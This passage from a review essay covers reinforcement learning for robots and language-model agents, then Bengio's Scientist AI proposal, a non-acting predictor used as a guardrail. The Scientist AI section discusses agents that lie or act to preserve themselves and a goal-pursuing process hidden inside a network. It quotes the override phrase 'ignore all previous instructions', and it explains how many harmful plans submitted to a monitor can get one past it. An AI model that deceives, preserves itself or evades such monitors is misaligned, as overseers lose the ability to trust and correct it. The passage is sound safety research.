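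VLAW uses failures to train the world model but not the policy. π∗0.6 also trains the policy on them, with a negative label. Zheng and colleagues train one action generator on successes and another on failures from the policy's own runs. As the robot chooses a movement, the second generator pushes it away from actions that tend to fail. They report higher success rates on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In all three methods, the most useful failures are the policy's own, because they cover the situations it gets into.

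### Practice without more robot time

Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, got a large improvement with no new attempts on a real robot. They trained Cosmos3, which like DreamZero generates video and actions together, on 40 to 200 demonstrations of each of four tasks. During this training, the share of generated videos that a classifier judged to end in success rose from 18% to 50%. But when the researchers fed the matching actions into a separate world model, only 6% to 13% led to success.

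They used this gap as a training signal. The policy generates a video and a set of actions, and the world model predicts a video of what those actions would do. The reward is higher when the two videos match and when the last predicted frame resembles a picture of the finished task. The video parts of both models stay frozen, so training can increase the reward only by changing the policy's actions.

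The final tests used a real arm, with 30 to 90 attempts per task for each version of the model. The last column shows π0.5 trained on the same demonstrations:

| Task | After demonstrations | After imagined practice | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a laptop | 22.0% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| Putting the right toy duck in a basket | 95.0% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into position | 23.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% |
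| Stacking four cups | 33.3% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Average | 43.4% | 75.1% | 61.4% |

This is trial and error, like Dreamer 4's practice in imagined Minecraft, although all the real-world data were recordings. People supplied the demonstrations and a picture of the goal for each task.

It is a little surprising that this worked, because Guo and colleagues had found the same world model, Ctrl-World, too inaccurate for their tasks without further training. The tasks here were different, and the world model doesn't seem to have overestimated success on them. It predicted success for at most 13% of action sequences, while the policy trained on demonstrations succeeded 43.4% of the time on the real arm (though the two tests may have used different versions of the policy). Qiao and colleagues also found that success inside the world model peaked after about ten updates and then declined, possibly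 because the policy had begun taking actions that the world model couldn't predict well.

DreamZero had the opposite problem. Its actions usually matched its videos, but the videos were wrong. The difference may be because DreamZero learned the link between video and commands from 500 hours of varied data, while the model in this study had at most a few hundred demonstrations of each task.

### When practice in simulation made no difference to success

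In *RLinf-VLA*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train vision-language-action models in simulators whose physics engineers had written by hand. One model's average success rate across 130 simulated tasks rose from 42% to 98%. Another's rose from 54% to 96% on the kinds of scenes it had trained on, and from 39% to 82% on other kinds.

They then tried one task, closing a drawer, on a real arm. The first policy had learned from 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones, and the second had also practised in simulation. Both succeeded 8 times out of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to rule out a substantial difference, since 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. But the result does show that a large gain in simulation guarantees little about a real robot.

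The practised policy did close the drawer more efficiently. The cloned policy sometimes barely moved, and it copied the human operators' habit of rotating the gripper before pushing. Practice removed the rotation, since a reward for closing the drawer doesn't favour imitating the operators' style. Much of the benefit in the π∗0.6 results was also speed.

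## Language-model agents before and after reinforcement learning

Practice in simulation taught a robot arm to close a drawer more efficiently but did not raise its success rate. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning has a similar effect on language models. Some think it mainly makes an agent more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. Others think it lets the agent do tasks it would never have managed before, however many times it tried. If the first group is right, nearly all of an agent's skill comes from its earlier training, which is mostly prediction.

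### How predicting text leads to using tools

A lot of text records people making mistakes and then trying to fix them, which recordings of good drivers rarely show. For example, someone posts an error message on a forum, along with the command that caused it. A stranger suggests a fix, the fix fails, and somebody else notices that a file is missing. To predict the next line of a thread like this, a model has to learn which commands people try, what computers print in response, and what people do when a command fails.

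A scaffold can turn such a predictor into an agent. Sang and colleagues describe an early design called ReAct, in which reasoning, actions and observations alternate. Asked for the nationality of a certain film's director, a ReAct agent works like this:

1. A prompt explains the format and mentions a search tool. The model predicts how the text continues, first with a line of reasoning (it needs to know who directed the film) and then with a search request.
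2. The scaffold stops the model there, because the model would otherwise go on to predict the search results as well.
3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the real result to the text.
4. The model continues the longer text. It now has the director's name, so it searches for that person's nationality and then answers.

This loop does not require the model to have practised. Sang and colleagues call such agents "pipeline-based", because hand-written code supplies much of the structure. They contrast them with "model-native" agents, such as OpenAI's o3, which learned in training when and how to use their tools. Researchers disagree about how much that later training adds.

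### The dispute over pass@k

A success rate on single attempts can't settle this, because it mixes up whether a model can solve a problem with how reliably it does so. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves in a fraction p of attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate on the first to 90% and lowers its success rate on the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the original model has a 99.9% chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model solves only the first.

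Yue and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics and other problems answered in a single response. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with few attempts, but the base models caught up when both had many attempts. On this reading, reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and pretraining limits which problems it can solve.

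In reply, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that much longer reinforcement learning did extend what a model could solve. Wen and colleagues objected that a correct answer may be a lucky guess, a real risk when the answer is a whole number below 1,000 and the model has hundreds of tries. They counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct, and by that measure the trained models kept their lead. Other researchers have sided more with Yue. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites work that traces the apparent gains to behaviour already latent in the starting model. It also cites the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, described in the introduction, in which practice taught models to combine functions they already knew.

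The idea of a ceiling is part of the problem, because a language model normally gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability and so has some chance of writing any answer. Saying that a model "cannot solve" a problem therefore always means that it did not solve it in the attempts tested. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a test with 64 attempts will miss that ability about 94% of the time.

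Agents also need a second number. No amount of repetition will answer the question about the film's director if each attempt allows only one search, unless the model happens to know the answer already. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore defined pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction. To estimate it, they ran each agent n times with that limit and counted the successes, c:

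pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k runs chosen at random all failed. For example, if 4 of 64 runs succeed, pass@8 is about 42%.

### The same 200 questions, learned in two ways

Zhai and colleagues used the measure to compare imitation with practice. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, and gave it a tool for searching ten paragraphs per question, two of which contained the relevant facts. Half of the 200 training questions asked for a comparison, which takes two independent searches. The other half, like the question about the director, required a second search that depended on the result of the first.

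One copy of the model learned by imitating a written record for each question. The researchers built these records from the dataset's own notes on which paragraphs mattered, so nobody had actually searched for anything. The other copy practised on the same questions with a common method called GRPO:

1. The agent attempts a question eight times.
2. Each attempt earns 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't.
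3. Training compares each attempt with the average for the group. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so training makes the two successes more likely and the six failures less likely.
4. A penalty keeps the agent close to the original model, as in several of the Minecraft and robot experiments.

When all eight attempts in a group fail, there is nothing to compare. If the agent solves a question 5% of the time, this happens in about two groups out of three.

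The table shows how many of 100 new questions of each type the models solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search where they had the tool:

| Type of question | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two-step search | 77 | 73 | 81 |

After reinforcement learning, the agent could solve five two-step questions that it could not solve before, and it could no longer solve one. After imitation, it gained three and lost seven. The agent trained by reinforcement learning could solve nine questions that the imitation-trained agent could not, and the reverse was true of one question. Zhai and colleagues conclude that practice expands what an agent can do, and that imitating records of the same questions shrinks it.

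The numbers are small. If practice and imitation were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would still turn up about 2% of the time. That is suggestive, but it is the most striking of several comparisons. Neither agent is clearly different from the original model, since chance alone would produce splits at least as uneven as five to one about 22% of the time and seven to three about 34% of the time. The mathematics row gives a sense of the noise. The imitator solved five more problems than before, although neither copy trained on mathematics and there is no obvious reason why imitating search records should help. The researchers also trained an agent with a small bonus for finding new combinations of paragraphs, and it gained four two-step questions and lost three.

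On single attempts at the two-step questions, the practised agent did slightly worse than the original (33.5% against 36.3%), and it pulled ahead only after about four attempts. Yue and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics. The lower single-attempt score is surprising because the training method rewards each attempt separately, and it is another reason to repeat the comparison with more questions.

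The evidence is better on why imitation might narrow the range of searches an agent tries. Zhai and colleagues counted the different sequences of searches that each agent tried in 64 attempts at a question. The original model averaged 40.1, the practised agent 45.5 and the imitator 14.7. Making 64 attempts is much less useful if most of them repeat the same searches. The records the imitator learned from may be the cause, because they came from an answer key. Like the demonstrator who had been told which box held the prize, their imaginary author always knew where to look, so the imitator could learn little from them about what to do when a search finds the wrong paragraph.

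Practice did not, however, teach the agent to search for longer. Both the agent and the original model gained little from going beyond two rounds. The practised agent's searches were also fairly predictable to the original model, which gave each token in them a typical probability of 48%, compared with 32% for tokens in the agent's reasoning about the results. That suggests the agent had mainly learned to make better use of what it found. But when the researchers gave one model's search results to the other, the differences were under two percentage points and within the noise. Zhai and colleagues describe the overall change as a reweighting of strategies that the original model already had, which is closer to Yue's position than their headline result suggests.

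### Better runs without better steps

Zhu and colleagues looked at the individual steps. They used four kinds of task: writing code over several turns, calling software tools, querying databases, and crossing a simulated frozen lake. Most of the detailed analysis used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Given enough turns, the agents trained with reinforcement learning beat the original models, and they stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. These figures are the share of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts:

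| Task | A quarter of the turns: before | A quarter of the turns: after | All turns: before | All turns: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Code | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Software tools | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Databases | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

The advantage disappears when turns are scarce, which suggests that practice did not improve every action. To check, the researchers put both models in identical situations, drew 16 actions from each, and scored them. On the lake, they calculated each move's exact value by working backwards from the end. For code, they scored each version by the share of tests it passed.

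The trained agent had the better average in only 42.8% of situations on the lake and 46.8% in coding. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, the trained agent chose better in 65.7% of situations on the lake and 67.3% in coding. It also finished the task more often after the same error, succeeding 51.3% of the time against 38.6% on the lake, and 38.5% against 22.9% in coding.

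This is clearer evidence that practice helps than the count of solvable questions, because the gaps are larger and appear in two very different tasks. It agrees with *OpenForgeRL*, where reinforcement learning improved a language agent's recovery after failed commands. However, the researchers inserted these errors, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder for it to notice.

An agent that gets better at repairing its mistakes can complete more tasks even if it makes more mistakes. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and repairs 30% of its mistakes. It then succeeds at each step 93% of the time and completes the whole task about 23% of the time (0.93²⁰). If practice lowers its initial accuracy to 88% but raises the share of mistakes it repairs to 80%, it succeeds at each step 97.6% of the time and completes the task about 62% of the time. But repairs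 take extra turns, so a tight limit on turns removes much of the benefit.

During training on code, the average score for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score for single steps fell by 0.097. The reward probably encourages this tradeoff, because an agent that succeeds on the first try gets the same reward as one that needs three repairs, as long as both finish in time. The tradeoff would be a problem in a job such as transferring money, where a wrong action may be impossible to undo.

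Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix, gives each group of practice attempts a random turn limit, from a tenth of the usual number up to the full number, and the agent sees how many turns it has left. With a quarter of the usual turns, agents trained this way solved on average 7.5 percentage points more tasks than agents trained with the full limit. With all the turns available, they did about as well or slightly better. So the weaker steps came from how the researchers set up the practice, and varying the turn limit largely prevented them.

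### Ordinary steps and unlikely chains

The second half of their analysis shows why both sides of the pass@k dispute can be right. Zhu and colleagues took runs on command-line tasks and calculated the negative log probability of each action under the original model. The average was 10.25 for the original model's own actions and 12.20 for the trained agent's, so a typical action by the trained agent was about seven times less likely under the original model (e^1.95 ≈ 7). That is a small difference for a command that could be worded in many ways, and the two ranges overlapped heavily.

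Small differences multiply over a long run, though. Suppose a task needs 20 suitable actions in a row, with no chance to repair a mistake, and the original model picks a suitable one half the time:

0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001

If training raises each probability to 0.8, the chance of finishing is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

With 64 attempts per test, the original model will succeed in about one test in 16,000, and the trained agent in about half. Measured by pass@64, this would count as a new ability, even though the original model would have chosen each of the required actions half the time. In this case, "reweighting" and "expansion" describe the same change.

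In the real data, the trained agent gave its own successful runs a far higher probability than the original model did. The difference in log-probability reached about 228 by the end, a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹. This factor covers every word of the agent's reasoning, so small changes in style add to it along with changes in strategy, and a model usually gives its own writing a higher probability than another model would. The factor therefore doesn't measure how much more often the agent succeeded.

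### Before reinforcement learning is not before practice

Neither study started from a model trained only by pretraining, though both call their starting points "base" models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions, partly through reinforcement learning. Alibaba trained the small Qwen3 models partly on the outputs of larger models that had been through reinforcement learning. The comparisons therefore show what extra practice does for a small model that can already use tools, but not how capable pretraining alone would have made it. A model a hundred times larger might gain more or less from the same practice.

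The best-known test on a true base model is in mathematics. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its large base model, without first training it on example solutions. The model's first-attempt success rate on problems from the AIME, an American competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This shows how poorly a model trained only on prediction may use its knowledge. But a first-attempt score doesn't show whether the base model would have found the same answers with enough tries, and solving a competition problem in one go doesn't test the ability to work in an environment.

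A clean test on agents is getting harder to run, because records of agents at work now go into pretraining itself, as they did for AliceAI's base model. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), from the Nanbeige LLM Lab at the recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes how a small model can take in such records at two stages before it practises:

1. Pretraining covers 28 trillion tokens of text, including a small share of agent records.
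2. The model then imitates agents that worked through several scaffolds, such as Claude Code and SWE-agent, on tasks built from real software projects, office documents and online tools. Over three rounds, the agent records grow from 5.7% to 68.9% of the text it learns to predict.
3. Reinforcement learning comes last, with rewards for results and for some intermediate steps.

Successful runs often include mistakes. The model reads these mistakes and learns to predict the corrections that follow, but the developers do not train it to predict the mistakes themselves. Wang and colleagues treated human errors in much the same way when they trained OpenCUA to use a desktop computer.

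The first two stages train the model by prediction, but their records reflect a good deal of trial and error. For the software tasks, the developers kept only runs whose changes passed the project's tests, so the data carry information about what works, much as a reward would. The office tasks were carried out by open models that had very likely been through reinforcement learning. The developers also collected the new model's recurring failures and searched for software projects that would exercise the same weaknesses. The model's own behaviour therefore influenced which records it received, which strictly passive prediction rules out.

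Distillation of this kind can work better than the imitation in Zhai's experiment. Yue and colleagues found that copying a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. DeepSeek reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from its R1 system got 72.6% on the AIME at the first attempt, while the same starting model got 47.0% after reinforcement learning. The smaller model learned passively from R1's solutions, but R1 had learned to solve the problems that way through practice.

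These results probably differ from Zhai's because of the records used for training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them long written solutions in which R1 often checks and corrects itself, while Zhai and colleagues used 200 tidy ones. An agent can presumably teach a student model to recover from mistakes in the same way, if its records include the kinds of mistakes the student will make.

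### What better prediction might bring

Pretraining is also improving, and OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity make it possible to ask how much that matters. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the exact calculation. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(each token, given those before it)

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the loss on unfamiliar code was about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. The probabilities multiply across tokens, as the chances of success do across the steps of an agent's run, so going from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token stretch of unfamiliar code about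 three million times more likely.

Much of that improvement may concern details that don't affect whether a program works, such as variable names. Even a model with infinite perplexity could be extremely capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z.

OpenAI's history shows how far agents can advance while prediction barely improves. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), published on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the perplexity figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost the same, although the models are nearly three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the move to models that reason at length before answering. Over those years, OpenAI's products went from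 chatbots to systems that could carry out long tasks with tools.

It is harder to say how much of this came from practice itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but notes that developers were then both using more reinforcement learning and letting models write much more before answering. One of its four measures, based on a test that allows five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting.

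In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He asks whether both accelerations simply reflect when each company began using large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. That would fit the timing, but it is an outsider's guess.

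Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining. He measured how well the base models behind 19 open reasoning models, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, predicted new text. He then fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) and the release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So roughly half of the progress (52%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%) happened without any improvement in prediction. This half includes gains from distillation and longer reasoning as well as practice, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

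The balance may have shifted in February 2026, when, according to Cotra and Denain, the acceleration in pretraining described in the introduction began. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. In that case, the steep fall would be a one-off catch-up and might not continue. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI measured it on code and newer models train on more code. Ivanov got much the same result with perplexity on web text as with perplexity on code, which is some evidence against Ord's suggestion, but only for open models.

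Agents should gain something from better prediction. A stronger predictor will more often pick a suitable next action, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce. In Zhai's set-up, for example, raising the chance of solving a question from 5% to 20% would cut the share of groups in which all eight attempts fail from 66% to 17%. Better prediction could also teach agents to recover from mistakes, to the extent that the training text shows people or agents doing so. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects much more, predicting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

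However, loss is only loosely linked to agentic skill. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published his company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki's post itself lists advances outside pretraining among the limits of the measure.

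Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of general capability have so far shown no jump to match the sudden improvement in OpenAI's prediction loss. To explain the gap, the evaluation group METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a long output. Perplexity measures the prediction of one token at a time, while an agent has to make thousands of tokens of reasoning and commands work together. If METR is right, a model could become much better at predicting single tokens without improving as much at using long outputs until further training teaches it to.

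## Scientist AI: a safety proposal built on a predictor that does not act

Most language-model agents are trained first to predict text and then to earn reward. Yoshua Bengio wants to keep the first stage of training but drop the second. In February 2025, he and several colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to forecast events, suggest hypotheses and check the plans of other AI systems without pursuing any goals of its own. He founded the nonprofit LawZero that year to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal argument for the system's safety.

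Bengio explains the motive for Scientist AI in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). People write with goals in mind, so a model that imitates their text also picks up goal-directed behaviour. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever earns approval, which can include flattery. And since staying in operation helps with almost any goal, a system trained to get results may act to preserve itself even though nobody asked it to. Scientist AI addresses the imitation problem by changing how the training data present what people wrote, and the reinforcement learning problem by removing every training signal that depends on results.

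### Keeping claims apart from facts

The first step, called contextualization, sorts the training data into facts and "communication acts". Direct measurements, outputs of executed code, and proven theorems count as facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, the data would record that a company said its product was safe on a certain date, but leave open whether the product is safe.

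The system still has to estimate whether the product is safe, so training treats "the product is safe" as a hidden variable that might help explain what people said. Suppose the product starts with a 50% chance of being safe, and companies call 95% of safe products safe but also 80% of unsafe ones. The company's statement then raises the chance only to 54%. If an independent laboratory also calls the product safe, and laboratories say this of 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, the chance rises to 91%. Scientist AI would have to learn each source's reliability from the rest of its data.

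The network that does this is called the Predictor. It takes a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability that y is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the example is a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model also produces probabilities, but they describe which words are likely to come next. The Predictor's target is

P(y | x, D)

where D is the whole dataset and P is a prior that favours simpler causal explanations. In this design, an "honest" Predictor is one that reports its best approximation of this number. It can still be wrong, if the data are poor or the computation is too short.

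For difficult questions, a second learned component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. The system repeats this for several sets of statements and averages the results.

The Predictor trains only on data supplied by people and instruments, without rewards. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Bengio and colleagues say it should not start from an existing language model, which would already have learned from unsorted text, but they think fine-tuning a language model on sorted data would be a useful experiment.

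### Training that ignores consequences

Even a pure forecaster can have a reason to interfere with the outcome. LawZero imagines a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and is also trying to predict the result. He can ensure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. If developers scored a Predictor on how its published forecasts turned out, training could favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

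Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this. The developers fix the dataset before training begins, and no training signal may depend on what the Predictor's released answers cause. That rules out rewards for good outcomes and ratings from satisfied users. It also rules out saving several versions of the network and keeping the one whose forecasts did best after release. If the developers later observe what an answer caused, they can add the observation as another record in the dataset for a new training run.

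Under the formal definition, training is consequence-invariant if swapping futures that are equally likely given the past doesn't change which Predictors it favours. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin after the Predictor goes into use. If training favoured Predictors that led to heads, swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" would change which Predictors it favoured, so the training would not be consequence-invariant.

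This protection works only where such a swap exists. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves left or right at each step, partly in response to the Predictor's forecasts. A Predictor that treats left and right alike can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because +5 has a mirror image at −5. But it could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

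The Predictor can answer questions about its own effects as long as it treats a released answer as an intervention, which is also the remedy for self-delusion in the slot-machine example. It may predict that publishing a forecast will start a panic, but training never makes it more or less likely to publish the forecast because of the panic.

### Deciding whether to answer

A scaffold stands between the Predictor and the user. LawZero gives the example of someone who asks how likely a certain procedure is to produce a dangerous amount of a toxin:

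1. The Predictor estimates that the procedure has a 55% chance of working. The user doesn't see this yet.
2. The scaffold asks for the chance that releasing the answer would lead to a harm on the designers' list. In the example it is 30%.
3. It asks for the chance of the same harm if the user gets no answer.
4. If the difference is too large, the scaffold returns only a symbol meaning "no prediction".

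Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the log-odds would rise from −4.6 to −0.8, making the odds of harm about 42 times higher.

The scaffold therefore takes consequences into account, but through a rule that people wrote and can inspect. It also has to handle forecasts that affect what they describe. Suppose the chance of a shop selling out tomorrow is 0.2 + 0.6q, where q is the published forecast. Publishing a forecast of 20% would make the true chance 32%, while a forecast of 50% would stay correct. If several forecasts would stay correct after publication, the scaffold may choose the safest one.

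LawZero expects familiar tricks for bypassing safeguards to work less well on this system because it was never trained to follow instructions. When a user types "ignore all previous instructions", the system records only that someone wrote those words. LawZero adds that the subject needs more study.

### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that underestimated harm in the wrong places could let a disaster through. The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that training produces one like this. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering at all. They then group all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones.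 At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks with random, untrained weights. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the bound is one in a million.

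The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The same bound then holds for the average over all bands. How much assurance the theorem gives therefore depends on how strong the case is that both factors are small.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually takes many mistakes that fit together. In one example, the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to many users who were healthy at first. Suppose this requires the Predictor to miss the danger in 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is

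0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues use this number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is reassuring almost entirely because it treats the mistakes as independent. A single flaw, such as underestimating the risk whenever a user sounds cheerful, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. If 1% of Predictors had that flaw, at least 1% would be dangerous. Neural networks do have flaws of this kind, such as the cloned driver's reliance on its brake light. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of how rare dangerous Predictors are can fail if harmful errors coincide with common ways for a network to be wrong.

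The argument for a small C_bad is that training receives no information about consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. That is plausible, but training could still favour them strongly by accident. For example, if the cheerful-user shortcut happened to be easy to learn, training would often produce Predictors that use it.

Nobody can calculate either factor directly. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would prove little. Random sampling would be especially uninformative in the bands that matter most, because an untrained network almost never predicts well. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics designed to sample such rare cases.

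The full argument also depends on several claims outside the theorem:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal answers treat equally likely futures alike | Proved from the definitions |
| The bound holds if training multiplies the dangerous share by at most C_bad | Proved |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued informally |
| Enough training brings the Predictor close to the ideal answers on the questions users ask | Assumed |
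| "Y is true" keeps its intended meaning in subjects with few verified facts | Assumed, with suggested tests |
| Many answers that each pass the guardrail don't add up to serious harm | Assumed, and to be checked for each use |

### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers danger that comes from unintended goals in the Predictor itself. It doesn't cover misuse by people, errors caused by too little data or computing power, questions designed to trick the system, interactions between several Predictors, or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. The person asking the toxin question may well intend harm, so stopping them depends on other safeguards. The guardrail might do so, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

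The designers also have to say which events count as harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition that a powerful optimiser could not exploit would arguably solve the alignment problem. They think an imperfect definition is good enough because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and nothing in training pushes the Predictor to find its loopholes.

They answer several other objections, including that a goal-pursuing process could develop inside the network and be concealed by reasonable explanations. They reply that the explanations have to contribute to the predictions. A false "safe" verdict would therefore need a chain of statements with consistent probabilities, and training penalises inconsistent chains. They concede that this only partly solves the problem of extracting a network's knowledge, because some of it may never appear in words.

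### What the system could do without practice

Another objection is that a useful system has to run experiments, look things up and adapt to what it finds. Bengio and colleagues assign these jobs to the scaffold or to people. The scaffold may search the web, query databases or run code. The results are sorted into facts and claims in the same way, then used as context for the current question. A learned component may choose which tools to use, if its training counts a choice as successful only when it improves the prediction. But if the Predictor learned from its own interactions and their results, the safety argument would not apply to it.

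The Scientist AI proposal describes what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and leaves testing to future work. It cites an early implementation of one ingredient, training a network to approximate the ideal probabilities, by Deleu and colleagues, who used it in 2022 to infer causal structures. The record of similar systems is the best guide to how competent the whole system might be.

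Experimenting looks feasible for a system built on the Predictor. In the earlier example of three lamps, turning on lamp 2 by hand shows which of two wirings is correct. The Predictor could estimate the result of each test under each wiring, and a short program could then choose the test that best distinguishes the two wirings. The program needs no reward for making discoveries. Simple programs have also explored better than language models in some evaluations, so moving this job out of the network may not be a handicap. In a laboratory, though, the scaffold would not start with a short list of possible tests, so the Explainer or another model would have to propose candidates.

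The scaffold could plan in much the same way, by proposing several actions, using the Predictor to forecast the result of each, and carrying out the best. V-JEPA 2 moved a robot arm this way, although people supplied the intermediate goals. The chess network reached grandmaster level in a similar way, but it had learned from Stockfish's score for every legal move, and no such record exists for running a company or managing a research project.

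Choosing the best of many predictions also tends to select the Predictor's mistakes, as it did in offline reinforcement learning. The same can happen when the Predictor serves as a guardrail. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor first estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. If the Predictor wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, it will stop a single harmful plan 99% of the time. But if the agent submits 100 harmful plans and the errors are independent, at least one will get through 63% of the time. Lu and Bengio recommend adding independent checks, monitoring and human approval to the Predictor's verdict.

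Scientist AI would lose the most skill on tasks that are learned by seeing one's own failures. The world model in the VLAW experiments often predicted success for attempts that failed, until it was trained on the robot's own attempts. Scientist AI could learn from such failures only if its developers added them to the next dataset and retrained it. Each training run would still be passive prediction, but the series of runs would not be, because the system's earlier outputs would influence its later data. The developers would also have to avoid choosing future versions by how well they performed in use, so a company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would seem to break the rule.

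Fast physical skills seem least suited to this approach. The Predictor judges statements written in language, mathematics or code, while a robot folding a shirt needs a rapid stream of motor commands. The scaffold could give such work to an ordinary trained policy, and Bengio and colleagues allow it to call untrusted agents if the Predictor checks their proposals. LawZero expects Scientist AI to provide this kind of oversight for other AI agents. The agent would then learn by practice, and the Predictor would only have to judge its plans. This would preserve more competence, but the Predictor would have to predict the effects of strategies that may not appear in its records.

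### Does rewarding results create unwanted goals?

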